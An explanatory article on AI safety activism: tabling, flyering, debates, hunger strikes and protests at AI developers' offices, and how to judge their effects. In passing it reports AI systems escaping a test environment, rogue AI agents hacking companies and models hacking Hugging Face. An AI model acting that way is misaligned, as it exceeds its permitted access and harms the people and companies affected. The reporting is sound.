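# Tabling and public debate as outreach for AI safety: what has been tried and what is known about its effects

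## What are tabling and public debate, and what are they meant to achieve?

Tabling means setting up a table or stand in a public place to talk to passers-by and hand out material. Flyering means handing leaflets to passers-by, with or without a table. Political parties, charities and student societies have long used both, and groups worried about advanced AI have adopted them. PauseAI, an activist network that wants to halt the development of the most capable AI models, advises its volunteers to set up a folding table on a busy street corner or campus, with flyers and a sign such as "AI could lead to human extinction. Change my mind."

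Some of the same groups, and others that do no street outreach, also take part in public debates, where speakers who disagree argue in front of an audience. In an Oxford-style debate, the audience votes on a fixed motion before and after the speeches. The side that gains more votes wins, and the change in a side's share of the vote is called its swing. Many events called debates have a looser format. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), an update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Isaac Asimov debate on AI had six panellists on stage with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and a planned debate at Yale on banning superintelligence became a fireside chat when a travel delay kept one of the two speakers away.

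Activists tell the public that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future, usually called existential risk from AI. AI developers, the companies building the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across almost all mental work, and then superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people. Activists argue that nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intend. If it pursues other goals and plans better than people do, they may be unable to correct it or turn it off. Stop AI, a more confrontational group, compares this danger to the way humans have wiped out less intelligent species. Barten and Meindertsma, the founders of the Existential Risk Observatory and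 PauseAI, instead cite a statement by hundreds of industry and science leaders that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Activists differ on the odds. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10% within a decade was circulating at a Downing Street protest in September 2026, while MIRI's staff think extinction is the default outcome if nobody stops the AI race.

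### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI demands a halt to work on the most advanced models until they are proven safe and democracies have a way to stay in charge of them, according to its *About Us* page. Its name comes from an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. By May 2024 the network could coordinate protests in thirteen countries, though most of its protests have been small.

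Only two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, its director, Joseph Miller, told Foot in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). In November 2026 hundreds joined a march through London that PauseAI UK had called, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026). PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist. According to a statement reprinted alongside WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*, its volunteers agree in writing to stay nonviolent and obey the law, and its organisers vet protest signs and reject some.

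Stop AI grew out of a dispute over that rule about the law. Its co-founder Sam Kirchner had earlier run social media accounts and protests under the name No AGI, which joined PauseAI in a protest at OpenAI on 12 February 2024. The two groups already disagreed about the goal. PauseAI would accept AGI if someone could build it safely, while No AGI opposed it outright, according to The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*. Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter then pushed for illegal direct action. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out," and the two founded Stop AI in 2024. The group demands a permanent worldwide ban on AGI and uses both civil disobedience and ordinary protest. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares this method with that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. One member went to jail in 2026 for her part in a blockade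 of OpenAI's building, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). Stop AI removed both founders in 2025, Kirchner after an alleged assault on a fellow member and remarks renouncing nonviolence.

Two older organisations work mainly through the media and public events. One is the Existential Risk Observatory, which Otto Barten launched in Amsterdam in May 2021 to reduce the risk of human extinction "by informing the public debate". It places articles in the press, organises events, does research and advises on policy. It also campaigns for an international agreement called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

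The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000 and spent most of its history on the technical problem of building very capable AI without catastrophe. It concluded that this research was going far too slowly, and in 2023 it began to turn to communications and governance. MIRI wants major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024). In the same strategy document, it rules out spending on "grass-roots advocacy, protests, demonstrations", saying that this is not what it is good at, though some staff protest as individuals. Since then, its communications team has worked mostly on a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (MIRI, 2025), and the talks and debates of 2026 follow from that book.

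University AI safety groups are harder to profile because each is a student society with its own founding date and programme. They typically run reading groups, introductory courses and talks. Few make political demands like PauseAI's; mostly they want students to understand the problem and perhaps go on to work on it. The field has also widened beyond these groups. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, climate campaigners and Women's March among the partners in an October 2026 walkout to "Freeze AI", and their members may not share the concern about extinction.

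### Four aims

An activist at a table may want to inform the person who stops, persuade them, recruit them, or use them to put pressure on a company or politician. The groups' instructions do not always distinguish these aims. PauseAI's page on tabling opens with the value of "convincing people one-on-one", but its *Flyering Guide* advises, "Aim to inform, not to persuade". Its reasoning is that many people would worry if they knew what the volunteer knows, and many others already worry but don't know what to do about it. Informing differs from persuading because a passer-by can learn that hundreds of scientists signed a warning about extinction and still think the scientists are wrong.

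Campaigners disagree about whether the public needs to be made aware of the risk or told that it has a voice. Otto Barten puts awareness of existential risk from AI among the US public at around 15%, by the Observatory's own measurements, and considers low awareness a major reason why regulation fails. Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, thinks the public is largely supportive. "So it's not a question of convincing them," he said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*; he sees the task as telling people that they have a voice. Both could be right. In a British survey cited in the same article, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and a person can hold that view because of jobs, fraud or privacy without having heard the argument about extinction.

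Recruiting can succeed even if a table leaves nearly everyone unmoved, as long as it finds a few people who already wanted something to join. Its natural measure is the conversion rate, the share of people reached who take a defined next step, such as signing up or attending a meeting. This rate depends heavily on whether "people reached" means those who stopped to talk or everyone who was handed a leaflet.

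Some outreach is meant to put pressure on decision-makers. MIRI gives the conventional reasoning that elected politicians want to please constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it. Stop AI plans to bring 3.5% of the US population, about 12 million people, into peaceful protest, because a study of nonviolent movements found a very high success rate above that level. That study was about overthrowing governments, which is very different from banning a technology. ControlAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, holds no demonstrations, and its best-known result is a statement on extinction risk signed by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

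| Aim | Main audience | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Passers-by; journalists, who carry the claim further | Weeks later, more of the people reached can state the claim correctly than similar people who were not reached; more press articles explain it |
| Persuading | Students and others with time for a long exchange; politicians' advisers | People rate the risk higher, or back a specific policy, and still do so months later |
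| Recruiting | Students; passers-by who already worry | New people come to a meeting and remain active some months on |
| Pressure | Company staff, politicians, journalists | A named decision: an employee objects or resigns, a company changes a commitment, a legislator signs or votes |

Some of these results are much easier to count than others, and groups tend to count the easy ones. The Observatory chose to measure its success by the number of articles in major news outlets that mention "existential risk" in a relevant context, and aimed to raise that number by at least 25% in the Netherlands by early 2022. Anyone can check this count, but it doesn't show whether people read the articles or believed them.

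### Why a rise in concern proves little by itself

MIRI said in its 2024 strategy that it found the effect of op-eds, podcasts and interviews hard to measure. The effect of a live event seems easier to measure, because the audience can fill in a form before and after, but this method can also go wrong.

Suppose a student group plans a talk on AI risk and 200 students apply for 100 seats. On the application form, 40% of applicants agree that AI poses a serious risk of human extinction. The group allots the seats by lottery, and exactly 40 of the 100 winners had agreed. The organisers ask the question again at the end of the talk, and 42 of the 60 people who hand in the form, or 70%, agree. The group announces that the talk raised concern from 40% to 70%.

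Much of that rise comes from who stayed. Suppose 36 of the 40 students who already agreed stayed to the end, but only 24 of the other 60 did. Then 36 of the 60 people who answered at the end, or 60%, had agreed before the talk. Among those 60, the number who agreed rose from 36 to 42, an increase of ten percentage points instead of thirty. This distortion is called self-selection, and it arises when the people studied chose to attend, stop at a table or answer, and so differ from everyone else. It also affects who comes to the talk, since students who apply for a talk on AI risk differ from students who walk past the poster.

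Even the six answers are doubtful, because respondents filled in the form in front of organisers whose opinion they had just heard at length, and some may have ticked the box out of politeness. Researchers call this a demand effect, in which respondents give the answer they think the organisers want. An anonymous form reduces the effect a little. A survey some weeks later, from someone with no visible tie to the event, reduces it more and also shows whether the change lasted.

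So far the student group has only a pre/post survey, which asks the same people the same questions before and after the talk, with no comparison group. The survey that MIRI cites for its president Nate Soares's book talk at Harvard also compared views before and after the event. Suppose the student group writes to all 200 applicants a month later and everyone replies. Of the 100 who won a seat, 50 now agree, ten points above where they started. But 48 of the 100 who lost the lottery now agree too, because every newspaper has since run a story about an AI system that broke out of its test environment. The lottery losers are a control group, comparable people who did not receive the outreach and whose answers show what would have happened without it. The best estimate of the talk's effect after a month is therefore 50 − 48 = 2 percentage points, not ten. With 100 people on each side, the margin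 of error on that difference is about plus or minus 14 points, so the true effect could well be zero. Detecting a two-point effect dependably with this simple comparison would take nearly ten thousand people on each side.

Foot reports that in September 2026 tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, after high-profile stories about rogue AI agents hacking companies and the warnings of a 10% chance of extinction. A volunteer running a table that fortnight would probably have collected more names than usual, and surveys before and after almost any event held then would have recorded rising concern. A street table has no list of applicants to choose from by lottery, but organisers could randomly pick which days or street corners get a table and then compare sign-ups with and without one.

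## What happens at an AI safety street table?

Volunteers first choose a spot. In its flyering guide, PauseAI recommends public universities above all, because parts of the campus are open to anyone, crowds gather at predictable hours, and students are curious and may have free time. It sees no need to target particular students, since all kinds of people worry about AI. Markets, parks and busy pavements are other options where local laws allow. Moving to a slightly busier place might double the number of flyers a volunteer hands out, but moving every five minutes leaves less time for handing them out.

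Besides the folding table, PauseAI suggests bringing chairs, a sign and a companion to take turns with. Even a short outing needs at least 100 flyers. Double-sided colour printing can cost about a dollar a flyer, or about $100 for 100, though single-sided flyers are cheaper. A volunteer without a table can stand an A-frame sign at their feet. PauseAI recommends staying for at least a couple of hours, because beginners need time to get comfortable.

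The guide describes the approach in detail, partly to help volunteers who find talking to strangers hard. Volunteers are meant to ignore people who are looking at their phones, deep in conversation or more than about six metres away. They look directly at the next person, hold out a flyer and ask, "Can I get you a flyer?" PauseAI prefers this to "Can I give you a flyer?" because it thinks "get" sounds more like a favour. If the person asks what it is about, the volunteer can answer that they are trying to close the gap between what experts say about AI and what most people know. More people refuse a flyer than accept one, and some say they agree but still don't want it. The advice comes from volunteers' experience, and PauseAI cites no test of one wording against another.

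Once somebody stops, the volunteer has to decide how long to talk. If the volunteer could otherwise hand out one flyer a minute, a ten-minute conversation means ten fewer flyers. If the aim is to recruit, the conversation is worthwhile only if the person who talked is more than ten times as likely to come to a meeting as a person who only took a flyer. That is quite possible, since many flyers probably go unread. PauseAI gives no figures for either likelihood. It says good conversations can be very valuable, but advises volunteers to move on from hostile or unproductive ones.

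Recruiters also need something to invite people to. In its guide to local organising, PauseAI recommends that flyers list upcoming events and that every attempt to recruit include a clear request, such as coming to a welcome meeting at the library the next evening. An established group can use the table for other purposes, such as asking people to write to their elected representatives, with a QR code on the flyer that links to instructions.

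PauseAI encourages volunteers to film their conversations for social media or stream them live, and offers to edit the footage for those who can't. The footage could in principle reach thousands of people, even if only twenty visit the table.

### Convincing or informing

PauseAI's advice to convince people at a table but only inform them with a flyer makes some sense. Someone who walks up to a "Change my mind" sign has chosen to argue and probably has a few minutes, so the volunteer can ask what they know and think about AI and then address their particular concern. A volunteer handing out flyers on the pavement is a stranger with an unknown agenda and has only a few seconds. PauseAI expects people to get curious when they hear that something they don't know about might affect them. Arguing with one sceptic for an hour also leaves less time to find passers-by who are already worried.

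In practice, informing and persuading overlap. The line about closing the gap with the experts contains no argument, but PauseAI recommends it partly because appeals to authority persuade people. Telling a passer-by that experts fear a catastrophe, without mentioning that other experts disagree, steers them toward one view.

PauseAI warns that mentioning extinction right at the start can put people off, yet the sign it suggests for the table opens with extinction. One defence of the sign is that people with no interest keep away, which saves the volunteer's energy, and those who come over know what to expect. But it may also keep away people who would have listened to a gentler opening. A group could find out how many people it loses this way by alternating the sign with a gentler one on the same corner and counting who stops.

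Many people who stop have other worries about AI, such as their jobs. PauseAI advises answering "yes, and" by acknowledging the concern, not trying to replace it, and inviting the person to join anyway. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch's 2026 account of its own work, describes job losses and autonomous weapons as important in themselves and also as "a good stepping stone" towards confronting extinction, because people find them easier to picture. The branch admits that campaigners face strong short-term incentives to water down the message, and it relies on having the demand for a pause in its name to prevent this. One person at PauseAI Global initially favoured the stepping-stone theory but turned against it after weighing it up for about a year.

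This disagreement affects how to read a sign-up sheet. If volunteers follow the "yes, and" advice, a name on the sheet means that someone dislikes something about AI and is willing to say so, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they have taken in the argument about extinction. At a PauseAI US conference in Washington in 2026, an organiser described a petition table where people saw "AI" on the banner and asked whether the table was for or against it. Many signed as soon as they heard it was against.

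### What activists say they met

PauseAI's flyering guide includes a first-hand account by Nathan Metzger, a volunteer who describes himself as an introvert with high social anxiety. The thought of engaging strangers made him feel physically ill, but he ordered the supplies, chose a day and a place, and went alone. After about an hour he felt he knew what he was doing, and after some good and some bad encounters he noticed that he was no longer scared and was even having fun. The account is meant to encourage beginners, and it is decent evidence that a very nervous person can do this. However, it contains no count of flyers or conversations, and the guide would be unlikely to feature a volunteer who had a bad time and left early.

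A longer account comes from an activist who travelled from Chicago to Berkeley by bicycle and train in June 2026 to attend a month-long course for people who make online videos about AI. His plan, *bike trip*, was to ask everyone he met to complete the sentence "In 10 years, AI will ______." This is a good opening question because it doesn't reveal the interviewer's opinion.

He came away thinking that almost nobody outside the technology world knows what is going on in AI. The people he met had no paid AI subscription, had never heard of AI tools that write software, and didn't know how capable the newest models were. One of his interviewees was the city clerk of Danville, Iowa, a town of about 900 people. He guessed that the clerk was about as well informed as anyone there.

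He also found it surprisingly easy to worry people. Most readily believed that AI was already as smart as they were, or nearly, and that something far smarter would arrive within ten or twenty years. When he asked what would happen then, they typically said it would be pretty scary. Hardly anyone argued, as people often do online, that the risk is worth taking because AI might lengthen our lives. He concluded that activists should spread the word widely and not bother to argue, which is close to PauseAI's advice on flyering.

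Many of them already knew the idea of human extinction, mostly from films, and would agree without much feeling that it sounded possible. They reacted much more strongly when the activist asked them to imagine a world where machines do everything and the state looks after everybody. They could still work if they liked, but nobody would need them to. Most people hated this. The activist thought such a world would be rather good, and was surprised that it seemed to upset them more than extinction did.

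One possible explanation is that extinction seems too large and too much like a film plot to feel real, whereas everyone can imagine being useless. Another is that people who call extinction "possible" mean only that it is conceivable, and would put the chance very low if asked for a number, which would make their calm reasonable. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, and what a volunteer should say next depends on the answer.

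Other campaigners describe similar encounters. A volunteer who runs PauseAI's welcome meetings expects a quarter to a half of the people at a street table to be open to the argument about extinction, or to have heard it already. The volunteer says most of the rest won't contradict it, but pay far more attention to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. In this volunteer's experience, the real resistance comes from people who think social change is impossible. Guido Reichstadter, the co-founder of Stop AI, says in *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an interview outside Anthropic's headquarters, that he has spoken to hundreds or thousands of people on the street and that many immediately say AI is going to "end up killing us all". He doesn't say what proportion of them do.

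### The few reports with numbers

PauseAI's Australian group published a rare count from a stall at an event called SouthFest in November 2025. Thirty-four people stopped to talk for more than a minute, and two of them (6%) sent in selfies for a photo petition. With so few people, the true rate for stalls like this one could be anywhere from about 1% to 20%. The rate among everyone who walked past must have been lower, but it can't be calculated without a count of passers-by. A selfie is also a lot to ask of a stranger, and a request for a signature or an email address might have done better. Only five people in Australia took part in the photo petition that month, so two from a single stall was a fair result for a very small group.

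Thirty-four conversations fit PauseAI's estimate that a table lets volunteers talk to "potentially dozens of people in a few hours". But PauseAI also observes in the same guide that the best volunteers are often people the organiser already knows. Similarly, *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* reports that, despite the work put into flyering and promotion, virtually everyone at the protest seemed to have a personal connection to someone else attending. Flyers evidently didn't bring most of them there, though a flyer might still reach someone who then invites people they know.

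The most careful attempt to record what strangers think is a survey, *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, rather than a table. An independent researcher, sometimes accompanied by friends, questioned 101 people face to face in New York and New Jersey. The researcher reached about half of them by ringing doorbells and approached the others outdoors, mostly in parks. Around ten answered in Spanish. One question was about superhuman AI, described as AI far smarter than any human at nearly everything. Of the 96 people who had an opinion, two wanted companies to develop it under current regulations or as fast as possible. The other 94 wanted much stricter rules or no superhuman AI at all.

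That is close to unanimity, but in an ordinary poll from the same state, Siena University's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* (2026), 43% of 810 New York State residents thought the disadvantages of AI were too great and 37% disagreed. Both results could be correct because the questions are so different. A person may like the AI on their phone and still not want a company to build AI that outsmarts everybody. So near-unanimous agreement about superhuman AI at a table doesn't show that nearly everyone is against AI.

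The New York interviewer described several problems with the questionnaire. One question asked whether people would be more likely to vote for a politician who supported "limits on developing more powerful AI". Some people seemed to hear only the last few words. They said that they hated AI and never used it, then answered that they would be much less likely to vote for such a politician. At least one person took a similar phrase, "controls on developing more powerful AI", to mean that politicians would get control of the AI. Reading out every possible answer confused people, so the interviewer usually listened first and then offered the two or three closest options, which required a good deal of judgement. A few respondents had never heard of AI, and their answers depended on how the interviewer explained it. Since people misunderstood even prepared questions, a nod at a noisy street table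 is very weak evidence of what someone believes.

### How much weight the reports can bear

The activists' accounts agree that strangers are seldom hostile, that many already dislike AI, and that loss of work or purpose tends to hold their attention better than extinction does. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) partly supports this. It collected spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 US adults and found widespread concern, though people also used AI and saw its potential. The activists rarely mention meeting people who use AI or see its potential, perhaps because people who are happy with AI have little reason to stop at a table against it.

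Conversations at a table are a poor measure of public opinion, mostly because the people who stop are not a representative sample. PauseAI reports that the vast majority of interactions are positive, but this is partly because it tells volunteers to skip anybody who looks busy, let the sign put off the uninterested and leave conversations that go badly. Suppose 1,000 people pass a table, of whom 500 are not worried about AI, 400 are slightly worried and 100 are very worried. If 2% of the unworried stop, 5% of the slightly worried and 20% of the very worried, the volunteer meets 50 people, 40 of whom are worried. That is four in five of the people the volunteer met, compared with half of everyone who passed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) guarded against this bias by selecting 2,000 US adults at random and weighting the results to match the population.

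Filming also limits which conversations people see online, because those who don't want to appear will walk on and the volunteer decides what to post. The videos may also draw fewer viewers than hoped. The cyclist's short videos typically drew 200 to 2,000 views each, and his most popular one featured a man talking about China. His account had about 120,000 views in its first month, yet he suspected that he might have achieved more by handing flyers to the people he met. According to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, nearly 60 people attended the course he was cycling to, where each had to post a video every day, and most of them never had one go viral, even with experienced help.

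People may also agree out of politeness, since telling a friendly stranger that AI sounds worrying is easy and often the quickest way to end the conversation. In the cyclist's interviews, people often complained about how much water AI uses, but when he told them that it wasn't a big problem, most said this was believable and dropped the subject. He concluded that water had never been their real concern. They could equally have been agreeing with whatever he said, in which case their agreement about superhuman AI should be doubted for the same reason. The order of his questions also made agreement easier, because he asked what would happen next only after people had accepted that a vastly superior AI was coming soon.

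None of these activists reports contacting the same people again a few weeks later, as researchers do in the better canvassing trials. So nobody knows whether people who were alarmed at the table were still thinking about AI a week later, or whether they ever read the flyer. A group that keeps a sign-up sheet could write to everyone on it to ask, but the people who leave an address are the keenest of those who stopped. The group would learn little from their replies about people like the 32 visitors to the Australian stall who talked for a minute or more but didn't send in a selfie.

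## What has been tried outside AI companies' offices, and how have staff responded?

Unlike most people who pass a street table, the people who walk into an AI developer's office have some direct say over how AI is built. An engineer can refuse a piece of work, tell the public what the company is doing, or resign. Staff can also win disputes with their managers, as Lovely (2026) reported from internal Slack messages in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

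Activists also go to offices because journalists do, since a headquarters gives reporters a recognisable building and a company to ask for comment. Protesting there lets activists quote the company's leaders outside their own offices. In its notice for a protest at OpenAI in February 2024, PauseAI reminded readers that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked of hitting the brakes "if AI models are improving in ways that we don't fully understand".

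Supporters of a 2025 hunger strike outside Anthropic defended choosing the company as a first target, which can seem odd because Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer. They argued that many of its employees care about safety, so a man starving at the entrance would start more arguments inside than he would elsewhere. They also expected OpenAI to remove a protester sooner because Stop AI had already caused trouble there.

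Activists have asked different things of staff. In 2024 they begged OpenAI's engineers to quit. But a company can hire replacements, and if the most worried people leave, it loses those most likely to object from within. Raemon (2026) made a different appeal to Anthropic's employees in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*. He thinks they need a very strong reason to keep doing their day jobs when they could spend all their time and social capital arguing with their leaders, or telling politicians that the law should stop the company.

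### Tables, flyers and debates

Reports of actions at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe rallies, marches, hunger strikes and blocked doors. They mention conversations only in passing, and none describes an information table for staff or a debate between activists and employees. As far as the published record shows, the gentlest methods have not been tested on the audience with the most influence over AI.

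Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter came closest to running a table during his 2025 hunger strike, when he set up an A-frame sign and a folding chair outside Anthropic's building in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He stayed for a month, so employees who came in regularly had many chances to stop, but nobody has published a count of how many did.

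Employees probably have more reason than students to avoid stopping to talk. A student at a campus table loses only a few minutes, but an employee outside the office may be seen by colleagues or filmed. Joining a public debate would probably be harder still, because the employee would have to defend or criticise the company on the record. One PauseAI volunteer, who gave up a career in machine learning research to join, says activists struggle to get engaged two-way conversation with staff at the leading companies.

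### Rallies and marches

On the evening of 12 February 2024, dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters as employees were leaving. PauseAI and No AGI, the forerunner of Stop AI, had called the rally. The groups pleaded with engineers to stop work on advanced systems. They also demanded that OpenAI drop its military clients, because the company had just deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy. VentureBeat interviewed both organisers but quoted no employees.

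We can roughly check whether the demand about military work had any effect. In 2026 OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the main supplier of AI services to the US military, which drew a new crowd of protesters to its office. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a handful of apparent employees walking in and out, "studiously avoiding eye contact". By then, OpenAI was reportedly back in talks with the Pentagon to add safeguards to the contract, after an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public. Those talks are the closest thing to a concession in any of these episodes, but the protest was a small part of a wide public backlash, and OpenAI kept the contract.

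PauseAI protested at Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 over a narrower complaint, that the company had broken its safety commitments. The group calls this its biggest protest up to then and held its first training event for activists alongside it. Campaigners marched in London again in February 2026.

By then a new group, Stop the AI Race, was forming in San Francisco around Michaël Trazzi, who had been on hunger strike at DeepMind. On a Saturday in March 2026, nearly 200 people rallied at Anthropic and then marched to OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history, according to Futurism. He said he was worried about AI that can automate AI research and improve itself. That concern was missing from some of the coverage. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI-generated articles showed a dense crowd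 around a woman screaming into a megaphone in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner.

The July march was larger. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco*, photographed marchers walking from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind with "STOP THE AI RACE" and "PAUSE AI" banners.

In October, about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office for the "Freeze AI Now" rally, with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". It was one of many rallies that day, in 50 US cities and on college campuses. This time the protesters were mainly addressing Congress. Irreplaceable, the coalition behind the walkout, wants federal laws on AI, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). An organiser from Stop the AI Race also spoke outside OpenAI's office.

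More than 100 people protested at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day of its stock market debut, which was the largest ever. Another protest took place in New York the same day. The main demand at the headquarters was a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. The speakers included David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, was in the crowd, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). He is the only current or former employee of an AI developer whom the reports identify at any of these protests.

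| Date | Day | Place | Action | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2024 | Monday evening | OpenAI, San Francisco | Rally by PauseAI and No AGI | Dozens |
| September 2025 | Daily | Anthropic, San Francisco; Google DeepMind, London | Hunger strikes | 3 |
| March 2026 | Saturday | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | March by Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | Saturday | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | March | Hundreds |
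| 10 August 2026 | Monday | OpenAI, Washington | Two-hour occupation by students | 13 |
| 20 October 2026 | Tuesday | OpenAI, San Francisco | Irreplaceable's walkout | About 24 |
| 19 November 2026 | Thursday | Anthropic, San Francisco | Rally, then blocked doors | Over 100 |
| From 23 November 2026 | Daily | Anthropic, San Francisco | Hunger strike | 1, joined at times by others |

The two biggest marches took place on Saturdays, when supporters are free and most office workers are at home. That timing helps a group draw a large crowd and get photographs, but it is a poor way to reach staff. Protesters can reach far more employees by rallying at closing time on a Monday, even with a much smaller crowd. Stop the AI Race seems to have noticed the problem, because it scheduled a later march for nine to noon on a Thursday. The route ran from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall, and Trazzi asked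 company employees to join in calling on the mayor to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within San Francisco.

### Hunger strikes

Reichstadter stopped eating on 1 September 2025 and took only vitamins and electrolytes. He called on Anthropic's "management, directors, and employees" to stop what they were doing, and delivered a letter asking the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing the most advanced AI. His protest inspired Trazzi to begin one outside Google DeepMind in London, and a third man also fasted that month. The London strike ended before Reichstadter's, which lasted 30 days. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes. Neither company responded, according to UnHerd.

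Trazzi had tried to make his demand easy to accept. He asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. He told Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks". Hassabis didn't make the statement, but Trazzi said that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on the letter, and he assumed that Hassabis had read it. If so, the strike got a message to the head of the company, though an email might have done the same.

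The next striker, 22-year-old Elliot Callender, asked for more. He began posting daily updates from outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026 and was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. Anthropic could meet two of them alone, either by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products or by halting its AI research, development and training and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could meet two more by ratifying such a treaty or by using executive powers to halt self-improving AI within the United States.

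The other four conditions don't require anyone to give in. Callender would leave if his health fell below his own limits, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, if someone produced a credible new framework for how agents make decisions, or if he found a better use for his time. So the end of the strike won't by itself show that it worked. Even a warning label would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that AI could end humanity.

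Others joined Callender for short periods. Davis (2026) reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Sky Parker planned a four-day fast, and that on Thanksgiving several people sat with him around a table with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment.

### Blocked doors and occupied lobbies

Before a Saturday protest in February 2025, Stop AI announced that six or more people would sit at OpenAI's entrance and risk arrest. Police arrested three protesters for trespassing after they allegedly refused to leave the company's property, according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Press accounts differ on whether protesters that month only sat in front of the doors or also locked them. The group wanted the US government to shut down OpenAI and permanently ban AGI.

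These protests have stayed small, partly because blocking a door can have serious legal consequences, as it did for the member jailed in 2026. Stop AI's event page lists 42 attendees for another demonstration at the same building.

In August 2026 other activists went inside. Thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before being forcibly removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Four days later, demonstrators entered the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, wearing hot pink "AI agent" vests, carrying balloons and singing "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". The joke probably referred to the recent case in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The protest drew national attention, according to *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026). Balloons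 are easier for employees to walk past than a chained door, and less threatening.

The rally on Anthropic's listing day combined several methods. It began in the late morning, and by half past two, when much of the crowd had gone, police had handcuffed at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the lobby doors. Pho (2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*) then saw officers form a wall around the entrance while Stop AI's members paced outside with their signs. For the rest of that afternoon, an employee who wanted to talk to a protester would have had to do so in front of the police.

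Very few people in the movement take such risks. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, notes the gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. Some observers may conclude that advocates who don't take these risks don't believe their own warnings. Those advocates may also doubt that blockades work, and experiments from other causes give them some reason to choose carefully which kind of disruption to use.

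### What staff and companies did

The companies have usually stayed silent. The few signs that staff reacted are weaker than they first appear, with one possible exception.

Callender says that during his fast he talked to several Anthropic employees, and to people he believed were from the venture capital firm a16z, and that they were sympathetic. The claim comes from InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article that repeats another site's report. Even if his account is accurate, few people would tell a fasting 22-year-old that he is wrong, and their sympathy might have been only concern for his health. No employee has publicly described these conversations.

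Jacob Coxon's resignation is the possible exception. He left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years, accusing the AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon later joined a rally, and activists outside AI companies' offices hope other staff will also resign, speak out and join rallies.

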